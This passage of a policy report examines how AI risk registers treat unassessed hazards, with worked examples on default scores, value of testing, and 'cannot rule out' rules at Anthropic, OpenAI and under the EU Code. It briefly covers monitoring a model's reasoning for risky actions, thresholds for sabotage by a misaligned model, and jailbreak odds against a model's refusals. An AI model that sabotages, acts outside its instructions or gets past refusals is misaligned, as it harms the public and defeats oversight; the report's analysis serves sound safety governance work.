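Here c is the product from the table, σ is the uncertainty about severity, h is the reliability of the detection (from just above 0 to 1), and κ is a setting that the organisation chooses. The logarithm of h is negative when h is below 1, so greater uncertainty or lower reliability reduces the score. For a new type of attack, Moran sets σ at half of c and h at no more than 0.5. With h at 0.5 and the usual κ of 1, the alert in the bottom row scores 2.5 + 1 × 1.25 × (−0.301), or about 2.1. If κ is 2, it scores about 1.7.

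This ranking, which Moran calls "risk-averse", avoids the risk of wasting time on false alarms. An organisation more worried about missing a new attack would want the opposite adjustment. Such an organisation can remove the penalty by setting κ to 0, but the alert still scores only 2.5.

If analysts had to investigate every unscored alert first, they might never reach the known attacks. Moran cites a survey of research which found that organisations receive more than 10,000 alerts a day and that about half are false. When Moran deliberately weakened the detector, the method scored 0.9963 for placing serious, genuine attacks near the top, compared with 0.8215 for a baseline method, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This is evidence that the method copes with unreliable detection, but it doesn't show that 5.0 is a good guess for a missing severity score.

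The midpoint of a scale is also different from the average of the known scores. The ten hazards in the previous section had scores from 2 to 16 on a scale of 1 to 25, with a mean of 7. Giving an unassessed hazard the midpoint score of 13 would have ranked it above nine of the ten. Using the midpoint can therefore be cautious or lenient, depending on the known scores, so an organisation that wants an average default has to calculate the mean of those scores.

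### The treatments compared

| System | What happens to a missing rating | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues' report card | A skipped aspect gets no risk level, and the maximum ignores it | Same as the lowest score |
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | The average leaves out experts who didn't rate the risk | Same as the average of those who did |
| Saeri and colleagues, three top concerns | An unfamiliar risk gets no vote unless the expert chooses it anyway | Tends to rank low |
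| Saeri and colleagues, "Don't know" answers | The methods section is silent | Could change whether there is a consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI welfare | The main figures omit it, with a warning in the text | No place in the main ranking |
| Future of Life Institute, practice that one company doesn't disclose | Reviewers decide, with no fixed value | Usually lowers the company's grade |
| Future of Life Institute, practice that companies rarely disclose | The Index has no indicator for it | No effect on any grade |
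| Moran, missing severity score | The method enters 5.0 out of 10 | Middle of the scale |
| Moran, missing severity and importance | The method multiplies 5.0 by 0.5 | 2.5 out of 10, which ranks low |

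## How the default changes priorities: a worked example

Suppose a developer has six hazards in its register and enough money this year to pay for safeguards and further tests for three of them. It scores each hazard by multiplying likelihood by severity, then chooses the three with the highest scores. The register below is invented, and its ratings are not estimates of real risks.

| Hazard | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Score |
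|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Biological misuse | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Fraud | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Loss of control | Not assessed | 5 | 5 to 25 |
| Automated AI research | Not assessed | 4 | 4 to 20 |

To rank the list, the developer needs a likelihood for the last two rows. The low default is 1. The average default is the mean likelihood of the four assessed hazards, (4 + 3 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.5. The most pessimistic precautionary default is 5.

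| Place | Likelihood of 1 | Likelihood of 3.5 | Likelihood of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber offence, 16 | Loss of control, 17.5 | Loss of control, 25 |
| 2 | Biological misuse, 15 | Cyber offence, 16 | Automated AI research, 20 |
| 3 | Fraud, 12 | Biological misuse, 15 | Cyber offence, 16 |
| *Money runs out* | | | |
| 4 | Manipulation, 9 | Automated AI research, 14 | Biological misuse, 15 |
| 5 | Loss of control, 5 | Fraud, 12 | Fraud, 12 |
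| 6 | Automated AI research, 4 | Manipulation, 9 | Manipulation, 9 |

The developer has the same evidence in all three columns but funds work on a different set of hazards in each. Fraud scores 12 in every column, yet it loses funding in two of them because of the values entered in other rows.

Even "use the average" is incomplete, because it doesn't say what to average. If the developer averages the four scores instead of the four likelihoods, both unassessed hazards get 13 and tie for third place, with money for only one of them. Averaging the likelihoods makes more sense here because the developer already knows the severities. If somebody guesses the likelihoods instead, the guess will probably be near the middle, since people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. A guess of 3 for both hazards gives scores of 15 and 12, and the developer funds the same three hazards as it does with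 the average of 3.5.

### Rank ranges

An item's rank range runs from the best to the worst place it could take, given every item's score range. The developer finds it by trying all 25 combinations of the two missing likelihoods.

| Hazard | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 | 3 |
| Biological misuse | 2 | 4 |
| Fraud | 3 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 4 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 6 |
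| Automated AI research | 1 | 6 |

Either unassessed hazard could rank anywhere from first to last. Loss of control ranks first if its likelihood is 5. It ranks last if its likelihood is 1 and the likelihood of automated AI research is 2, because their scores are then 5 and 8. Automated AI research ranks first if its likelihood is 5 and the likelihood of loss of control is 3 or lower. It ranks last if its likelihood is 1, because its score is then 4 and every other hazard must score higher.

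The ranges also show which decisions don't depend on the default. Cyber offence gets funding whichever default is used, and manipulation never does, so the developer can start work on cyber offence while people are still arguing about the other rows.

A test could settle the budget without finding the exact likelihoods. Loss of control and automated AI research each always get a place if their likelihood is 4 or 5, and never do if it is 1 or 2. Ties are possible only at a likelihood of 3. It would therefore be enough for the test to show whether each likelihood is above or below 3. Telling a 4 from a 5 would not change the budget.

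These ranges treat the four assessed scores as exact, though they probably aren't. If the true likelihood of cyber offence were 3, its score would be 12 and it could also lose its funding.

### The objection to multiplying ratings

The scores rest on doubtful arithmetic. Ratings from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which means the numbers rank the ratings but don't measure the distances between them. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" makes no sense, and replacing the words with 3 and 2 only makes it look reasonable.

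This can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks scored under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the first leak's severity is rated negligible, so it ranks as a medium risk while the second ranks as a high one. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

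The invented register has the same weakness. It ranks biological misuse (likelihood 3 × severity 5) above fraud (likelihood 4 × severity 3). Suppose each step in likelihood means ten times as likely and each step in severity means twice as bad. Fraud is then ten times as likely and a quarter as bad, so its risk is 2.5 times that of biological misuse. If each step in severity instead means ten times as bad, the risk of biological misuse is ten times that of fraud. The register doesn't define its steps, so readers can't tell which order is right.

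*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) notes that national and international standards have encouraged organisations to use tables of this kind, although little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. According to Krisper, Cox and colleagues also found that the rankings can be worse than random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. This is a concern for AI because people often expect the worst harms to be the rarest. Ziosi and colleagues add that single scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when an organisation uses them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. The developer in this example uses them for both.

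Krisper recommends replacing the ratings with estimates of real quantities, given as ranges or probability distributions. This would fix the comparison between fraud and biological misuse, but the missing likelihoods would still be missing, and the choice of default would matter just as much. If every step on both scales means a factor of ten, the developer can add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The four assessed hazards then score 8, 8, 7 and 6, while loss of control scores from 6 to 10 and automated AI research from 5 to 9, depending on the default. The two unassessed hazards still get no money under the low default and still rank first and second under the most pessimistic one.

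### How a low rank keeps itself low

Under the low default, loss of control and automated AI research rank fifth and sixth, so the developer buys no tests for them. A year later it still has no evidence of their likelihood, so somebody enters 1 again and they rank fifth and sixth again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Meanwhile, the developer learns more about cyber offence, biological misuse and fraud, so the scores for those hazards look increasingly well supported.

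The average default only partly breaks the loop. Loss of control is tested in the first year, but automated AI research ranks fourth and has to wait. If the test gives loss of control a likelihood of 2, its score falls to 10 and the mean likelihood of the five assessed hazards falls to 3.2. Automated AI research then scores 12.8, just enough to take third place from fraud. If the test instead gives a likelihood of 4, loss of control scores 20 and keeps its funding. Automated AI research then scores 14.4 but is fourth again, so it remains untested because a different hazard proved serious.

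Under the precautionary default, the developer funds both tests at once but postpones work on biological misuse, a hazard for which there is evidence. This could become a problem on a longer list, because any unassessed hazard with a severity of 4 or 5 would outrank everything the developer had assessed, and three such hazards would take the whole budget.

Research on chemicals shows how long data gaps can last. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) counted how often 78 journals covered particular chemicals between 2000 and 2009. Six well-studied chemicals had 8,267 links to articles. Thirteen chemicals that EPA had named as high priorities in 2006 because it lacked data on them had 352. One of the thirteen accounted for 242 of those links, and five had none.

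Naming the thirteen chemicals as priorities made little difference. Links to the group averaged 36 a year before the list came out and 39 a year after. The exception was triclocarban, which rose from 8 links in 2000–2006 to 35 in 2007–2010. The ranking of the chemicals that journals covered most hardly changed over the decade.

Grandjean and colleagues suggest that chemicals stay prominent because researchers have already studied them. Laboratories own instruments that measure metals cheaply, and supervisors steer students towards methods they know. There are also legitimate reasons to keep studying these chemicals, since people are still exposed to many of them and some are useful reference substances. None of these researchers was following a register with a low default. The study is good evidence that researchers keep returning to what has already been studied, and some evidence that putting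 an item on a priority list won't change this unless money comes with it.

AI researchers have similar habits. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that policy based only on existing evidence neglects problems that are hard to study. Its example is social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group and check the result. But these models still show subtler biases in their choice of words and associations, which take much more work to measure.

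The developer could break the loop by reserving part of its budget for testing unassessed hazards, whatever their rank. It would then need some other way to decide which tests to fund.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth running if it is likely enough to improve a decision. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) describes the value of perfect information as the price a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn an unknown state without error. This value comes from uncertainty between states that require different actions.

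Suppose a model may have a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards will cause $100 million of harm. Safeguards cost $10 million and prevent the harm completely. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, and assume for now that the developer bears all the costs, including the harm.

Without a test, the developer compares the 10 for safeguards with the expected harm of 100p and takes whichever is smaller. With a perfect test, it pays for safeguards only if the capability is there, which costs 10p on average. The test is therefore worth:

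V = min(10, 100p) − 10p

At p = 0.05 the expected harm is 5, so the developer would release the model without safeguards. A perfect test cuts the expected cost from 5 to 0.5, so it is worth 4.5. At p = 0.1 the two options cost the same, and the test reaches its highest value, 9. Above that point the developer would install safeguards anyway, so the test helps only if it shows they are unnecessary, which becomes less likely as p rises.

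Because real tests miss things, the last column of the table is for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm.

| Probability p | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | No safeguards | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | No safeguards | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | Either | 9 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | Safeguards | 8 | 4.4 |
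| 0.5 | Safeguards | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Safeguards | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.05, the 80% test finds the capability 4% of the time, which adds 0.4 to the expected loss through safeguards. It misses the capability 1% of the time, which adds 1 through harm. The total expected loss is 1.4 instead of 5, a reduction of 3.6.

At p = 0.5 the same test is worthless, because the developer would keep its safeguards whatever the test found. After a clean result there would still be a 17% chance that the model had the capability, and the developer keeps its safeguards at anything above 10%. With these numbers, the 80% test has no value once p is above about 0.36.

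If a test costs 3, the perfect test is worth buying when p is between about 3% and 70%, and the 80% test when p is between about 4% and 25%. The developer can use these limits without knowing p precisely. If it thinks p is between 5% and 20%, either test is worth buying.

The answer does depend on the other assumptions:

- If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the perfect test is worth most at p = 0.01, so for catastrophic hazards it can pay to test for capabilities that are probably absent.
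- If the 80% test also raises false alarms for 10% of harmless models, its value at p = 0.05 falls from 3.6 to 2.65.
- If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the value of a perfect test at p = 0.05 falls from 4.5 to 2.

A test's value also depends on how long it takes. Suppose the model will be in use for ten months, with the harm and the cost of safeguards spread evenly over them, and the perfect test takes two months. The developer gets the benefit for only eight months, so at p = 0.05 the test is worth 80% of 4.5, or 3.6. The 80% test is worth the same if its results arrive immediately. If the perfect test took three months, the 80% test would be worth more.

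Chemical regulators have worked through this trade-off in much more detail. According to *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, a full set of toxicity tests for a pesticide can cost $8 million to $16 million, and testing and assessment together can take eight years or longer. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that subtracts the cost of waiting from the value of a test. In its examples, which rest on simplified assumptions, speed had a large effect on the result, even where the faster test removed less uncertainty.

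EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* applies the framework to a choice between an assessment based on a five-day animal study of gene activity and the traditional kind, based on a two-year rodent study. EPA presumed that the quick assessment was less certain but still preferred it in most of the scenarios it considered. *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) had reached a related conclusion about cancer tests of chemicals, that the best screening test need not be the most accurate or the cheapest. Hagiwara and colleagues also cite an early analysis which found that lifetime rodent tests were not worth their cost for most chemicals. So a developer can sometimes be right to leave a hazard untested, if it has compared the cost of the test with what the test might reveal.

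The method's weak point is p, because nobody has the evidence to estimate it. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of risks from human-level AI isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. Putting a price on harm is also contentious, and Hagiwara and colleagues note that the value assigned to a life can strongly influence the result. As with a score range, the developer can check whether both ends of the plausible range lead to the same decision.

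### Keeping the belief apart from the rule

The formula needs the developer's real opinion of p. It gives absurd answers if somebody copies p from the register's default.

Suppose the developer believes there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability. Under a low default, the register treats the capability as absent, and an analyst who takes this literally will enter p = 0. Under the most pessimistic default, the analyst will enter p = 1. The test is worth nothing in both cases, because either value implies that the developer already knows whether the model has the capability. With the developer's belief of p = 0.05, a perfect test is worth 4.5.

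A default is a rule for how to act while a question is open, and people can follow it without believing what it assumes. For example, people treat an unfamiliar gun as loaded without believing that most guns are loaded. The register should therefore record the belief, such as "p between 2% and 10%", in one field and the rule, such as "safeguards stay on until a test shows the capability is absent", in another.

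Testing is more valuable when the precautionary rule, rather than the developer's belief, decides what happens before there is a result. The developer has to pay 10 for safeguards until it has one, although it would otherwise have released the model without them. A perfect test cuts the expected cost from 10 to 0.5, so it is worth 9.5, compared with 4.5 when the developer could follow its belief.

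Hagiwara and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two kinds of regulator in their model. One weighs the expected health benefits against the cost of controls and can always reach a decision, however poor the evidence. The other follows a fixed rule. It imposes controls if a low estimate of the risk (the 5th percentile) is above a target, leaves the chemical alone if a high estimate (the 95th percentile) is at or below the target, and otherwise asks for more data. People's exposure continues as before while this regulator waits, so asking for more data has the same effect as a low default until the testing is finished.

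### Who gains from testing

So far in this example, the developer has borne both the cost of safeguards and the harm. In practice, much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the developer pays for safeguards but for none of the harm, its incentive to test depends almost entirely on the rule. The table shows the developer's expected costs in that case at p = 0.05, excluding the price of the test.

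| Rule | Cost without a test | Cost with a perfect test | Effect of testing on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required until a test shows absence | 10 | 0.5 | Gains 9.5 |
| Safeguards required only once a test shows presence | 0 | 0.5 | Loses 0.5 |

Under the first rule, the developer will pay up to 9.5 for the test. Under the second, it would refuse even a free test, because testing can only add to its expenses. The test is still worth 4.5 to everyone combined.

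The second rule is common in US environmental law. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that most of these laws don't require companies to study the harm they may be causing, and penalise them with extra regulation if they do. Drawing on work by the law professor Mary Lyndon, Wagner explains that the market doesn't correct this because safety research is expensive and often inconclusive, and customers can't verify a company's statements about its own product. Testing can also hurt a product more than it helps, since a finding of cancer in rats does lasting damage, while a clean result rules out only a few kinds of harm.

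Liability can make matters worse, because people who sue a company usually have to prove that its product caused their injury, and the company's own research may be the evidence they need. Wagner describes how Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. A court found that, by the time of the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. The US Center for Disease Control's second study of toxic shock syndrome isolated the cause in three to four weeks.

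Not testing can also backfire. Merrell Dow did little safety research on its drug Bendectin and was held liable for birth defects in early cases, although later evidence suggested that the drug caused them extremely rarely, if at all. A company with a safe product may therefore want to test it, but only if it already suspects that the product is safe.

Making the developer pay for some of the harm would help, though perhaps less than expected. Under the second rule, with p = 0.05 and a test that costs 3, the developer would have to pay for at least 70% of the harm before testing cost it no more than skipping the test. At 70%, its expected cost without a test would be 3.5, the same as 3 for the test plus 0.5 for safeguards.

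The first rule is also flawed because it rewards weak tests. If a clean result from the 80% test is enough to lift the safeguards, the developer's expected cost is 0.4, compared with 0.5 with a perfect test. With a test that never finds anything, the expected cost would be 0. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that developers can have an incentive to understate their models' capabilities to meet regulatory standards, and gives this as a structural reason why they may invest too little in finding hidden capabilities. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that when obligations grow with assessed risk, companies have a reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of the actual harm, for example by moving an activity to a place where the rules don't apply.

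Such a rule therefore has to specify how good a test must be before a clean result counts. If no existing test meets the standard, developers again have no incentive to test, because they will pay for safeguards either way. This is a current problem, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A workable standard might accept a clean result if it lowers the probability of the capability below a stated limit. A clean result on the 80% test, for instance, lowers a 5% probability to about 1%.

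Regulators could also make the test compulsory. The developer would then pay for it under either rule and couldn't save money by not testing. Casper and colleagues favour this approach. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to assess risks and report the results. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but is a reason to adopt duties to assess and report, because those duties produce the evidence. Without them, companies have what Casper and colleagues call a "perverse incentive" to avoid documenting dangers, and lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about what they write down.

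Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would be a burden, and they reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They accept this, but say it would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That may not reassure a developer worried about its costs, and the same worry makes testing unattractive under the second rule.

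A stronger version is approval regulation, in which a company can't get a licence for a product until it has run a minimum set of experiments, as with new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* gives several reasons to think that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

A compulsory test also needs somebody able to run it properly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators depend on companies to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models, so they have to stay on good terms with those companies. One interviewee blamed this dependence for short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks. An evaluator in that position may end up running the weak test that suits the developer, even if neither intends it.

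## Rules that treat an unresolved capability as present

A rule that requires safeguards until a test shows a capability is absent gives the developer a good reason to run the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on a version of this rule. When they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold, they applied safeguards as if it had.

### How the "cannot rule out" rule works

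The rule has three steps:

1. The developer runs a quick test, having decided in advance what score would make the capability very unlikely. A model that scores below that level is cleared, and testing can stop.
2. If the model scores higher, the developer runs fuller tests, such as attacks by human experts or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.
3. If those tests leave serious doubt, the developer applies the safeguards it would use for a model known to have the capability.

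A quick test can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. A model that fails a biology quiz probably can't guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but one that gets full marks may have only textbook knowledge and be unable to help someone whose cultures keep dying.

Suppose developers put 100 models through these steps, and ten of the models have the capability.

| Result | Models with the capability | Models without it |
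|---|---|---|
| Quick test clears the model | 0 | 60 |
| Fuller tests clear the model | 0 | 20 |
| Fuller tests show the capability | 6 | 0 |
| Doubt remains | 4 | 10 |

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, developers put safeguards on 20 models, the six with a proven capability and the 14 in doubt. If developers waited for proof, only the six would get safeguards, and four dangerous models of the 14 would go without. Covering those four means also putting unnecessary safeguards on the ten harmless ones.

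Most models whose status is uncertain lack the capability, so treating a model as dangerous doesn't establish that it is. The register should therefore keep the status flag at "inconclusive" while the safeguards are on. Otherwise, evaluators might never run the test that could justify removing the safeguards.

The table is accurate only if the quick test never clears a dangerous model. If it wrongly cleared two of the ten, perhaps because the testers gave the models poor tools, those two would never reach the fuller tests, and nobody would record any doubt about them.

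### Section 2.3 of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU Code. Section 2.3 commits OpenAI to treating one round of testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. If testers get a model to break into 6 of 20 practice networks, the company should assume somebody with better tools could get it into more.

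The same section covers safety margins. For example, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". Its testing follows the steps above, starting with automated tests with performance levels set in advance. OpenAI notes that some of these tests can help rule out a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has reached it. It then considers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and expensive outside evaluations.

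A test that gives only a lower bound can't strictly rule anything out, so the developer needs a gap between the score and the threshold that is wider than any improvement it expects from better tools. If the threshold in the example is 15 networks out of 20, a score of 2 is reassuring but a score of 13 is not, although both are below the threshold. OpenAI gives no figure for this gap in section 2.3.

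OpenAI also says that it has been cautious, which is weaker than promising to be cautious every time. The final decision about a threshold is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The rule also requires a threshold, and the framework has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The company later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

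The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or one whose abilities were past a threshold if stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company had to use the stronger safeguards if it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below, just as it did for a model past a threshold.

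Under these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours, which would give the company time to notice.

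Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided to prepare the safeguards in advance, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. This made caution much easier, because a developer that first has doubts a week before launch, with no safeguards ready, has to delay the model or release it unprotected. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

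The company still had to rule out the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic did so without having publicly defined ASL-4, although in 2023 it had promised to define it by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could compare Opus 4 with a higher capability threshold for weapons development, which it had published in March 2025. But outsiders could not see which safeguards the model would have needed if Anthropic had been unable to rule that capability out.

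### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. The policy no longer lists fixed safeguards for future levels and instead recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause catastrophic harm.

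Requiring developers to make a strong argument would keep the burden of proof on them, but Anthropic does not commit to following all its own recommendations if other developers do not. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

The thresholds also treat uncertainty differently. The threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model applies when it is "plausible" that the model could do lasting damage, so it can apply while the question is unresolved. The threshold for automated research applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is helping to double the rate of progress. The policy's automatic requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report depends on the same determination.

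In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, that finding would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

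Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model. A developer can therefore treat a threshold as met based on a forecast, before any test shows that a model meets it.

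On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks fit, without first showing that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's assessments of biological risk show that the same doubt can lead to different results at different capability thresholds. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, which it called a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, and kept the same biological safeguards for the related Claude Fable 5.1.

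Under a strict version of the rule, that uncertainty might have been a reason to apply the higher level. The practical difference may be modest, since Anthropic's main plan for the higher level is to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use. But a reader of the policy can't tell how much uncertainty Anthropic would accept before treating the higher threshold as crossed.

A developer can also take some of the steps required when a model crosses a threshold without determining that the model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold in its policy at the time, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to the analysis that the policy required only after a model crossed the threshold.

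### Astra

OpenAI's use of the rule for its Astra model is easier to follow, because the company settled the question within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

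- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

A model can be stolen or act outside its instructions before release, so OpenAI tightened its internal controls at once, while Astra was still in development. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

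Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

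The doubt proved justified, and waiting for the full evidence would have left Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But a single case can't show how often such doubts are right.

The finding did not stop the release, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. Once a developer treats a capability as present, the release decision depends on whether the safeguards work, which can also be uncertain. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who made five attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, so the chance of getting past every safeguard should be lower.

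### The EU Code's duty not to proceed

The EU Code, in Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's safety chapter, lets a provider proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Unresolved doubt about the risks therefore blocks the model, whereas an if-then commitment has no effect until someone finds a capability. If the provider cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting with the search for risks.

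Measure 4.1 requires the decision to include a safety margin that allows for three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. The Code gives the accuracy of similar past assessments as one factor to consider.

Suppose a provider sets a risk tier at 60% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 45%. Outsiders have typically scored 10 points higher with the provider's earlier models than its own testers did, and the provider expects new tools to add another 8 points after release. The adjusted score is 45 + 10 + 8 = 63, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. It also has to consider the chance that its safeguards will fail, which this sum leaves out. The Code contains no formula or minimum margin, so another provider could place the same model below the tier if it could justify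 smaller adjustments.

The Code's precautionary recital (its seventh) is weaker than its title suggests, because it does not tell providers to assume an untested capability is present.

The first recital is closer to the "cannot rule out" rule. Signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

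### The presumption based on training compute

EU law also has a rule that applies before anyone tests for a capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text:

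6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This model is just below the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would be just above it, at 1.08 × 10²⁵.

Article 52 of the Act lets the provider rebut the presumption. When it notifies the Commission that its model meets the condition, it can submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider makes no argument, or the Commission finds its arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification and the provider's duties still apply, so missing evidence counts against the provider.

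Compute is easy to measure, but it is a crude proxy for capability. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many far from the most advanced. They ask the Commission to update the threshold, explore criteria based on capability, and create a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. A slow appeal would leave a harmless model under all the duties for much of its useful life.

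### When no test can clear a model

The "cannot rule out" rule depends on tests that some models fail. In the earlier example, the quick test cleared 60 of the 100 models. If models improve until all 100 score highly, and fuller tests take too long to help, all 100 get safeguards, although 90 don't need them. The rule then can't help anyone decide which model is the most dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where the company's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

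The ambiguity also makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens.

Harder tests can sometimes restore the distinction, as they did for Astra after it scored 100% on ExploitBench. This approach suits hacking because testers can watch a model take over an isolated computer. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, so doubts about models' biological weapons capabilities may last much longer.

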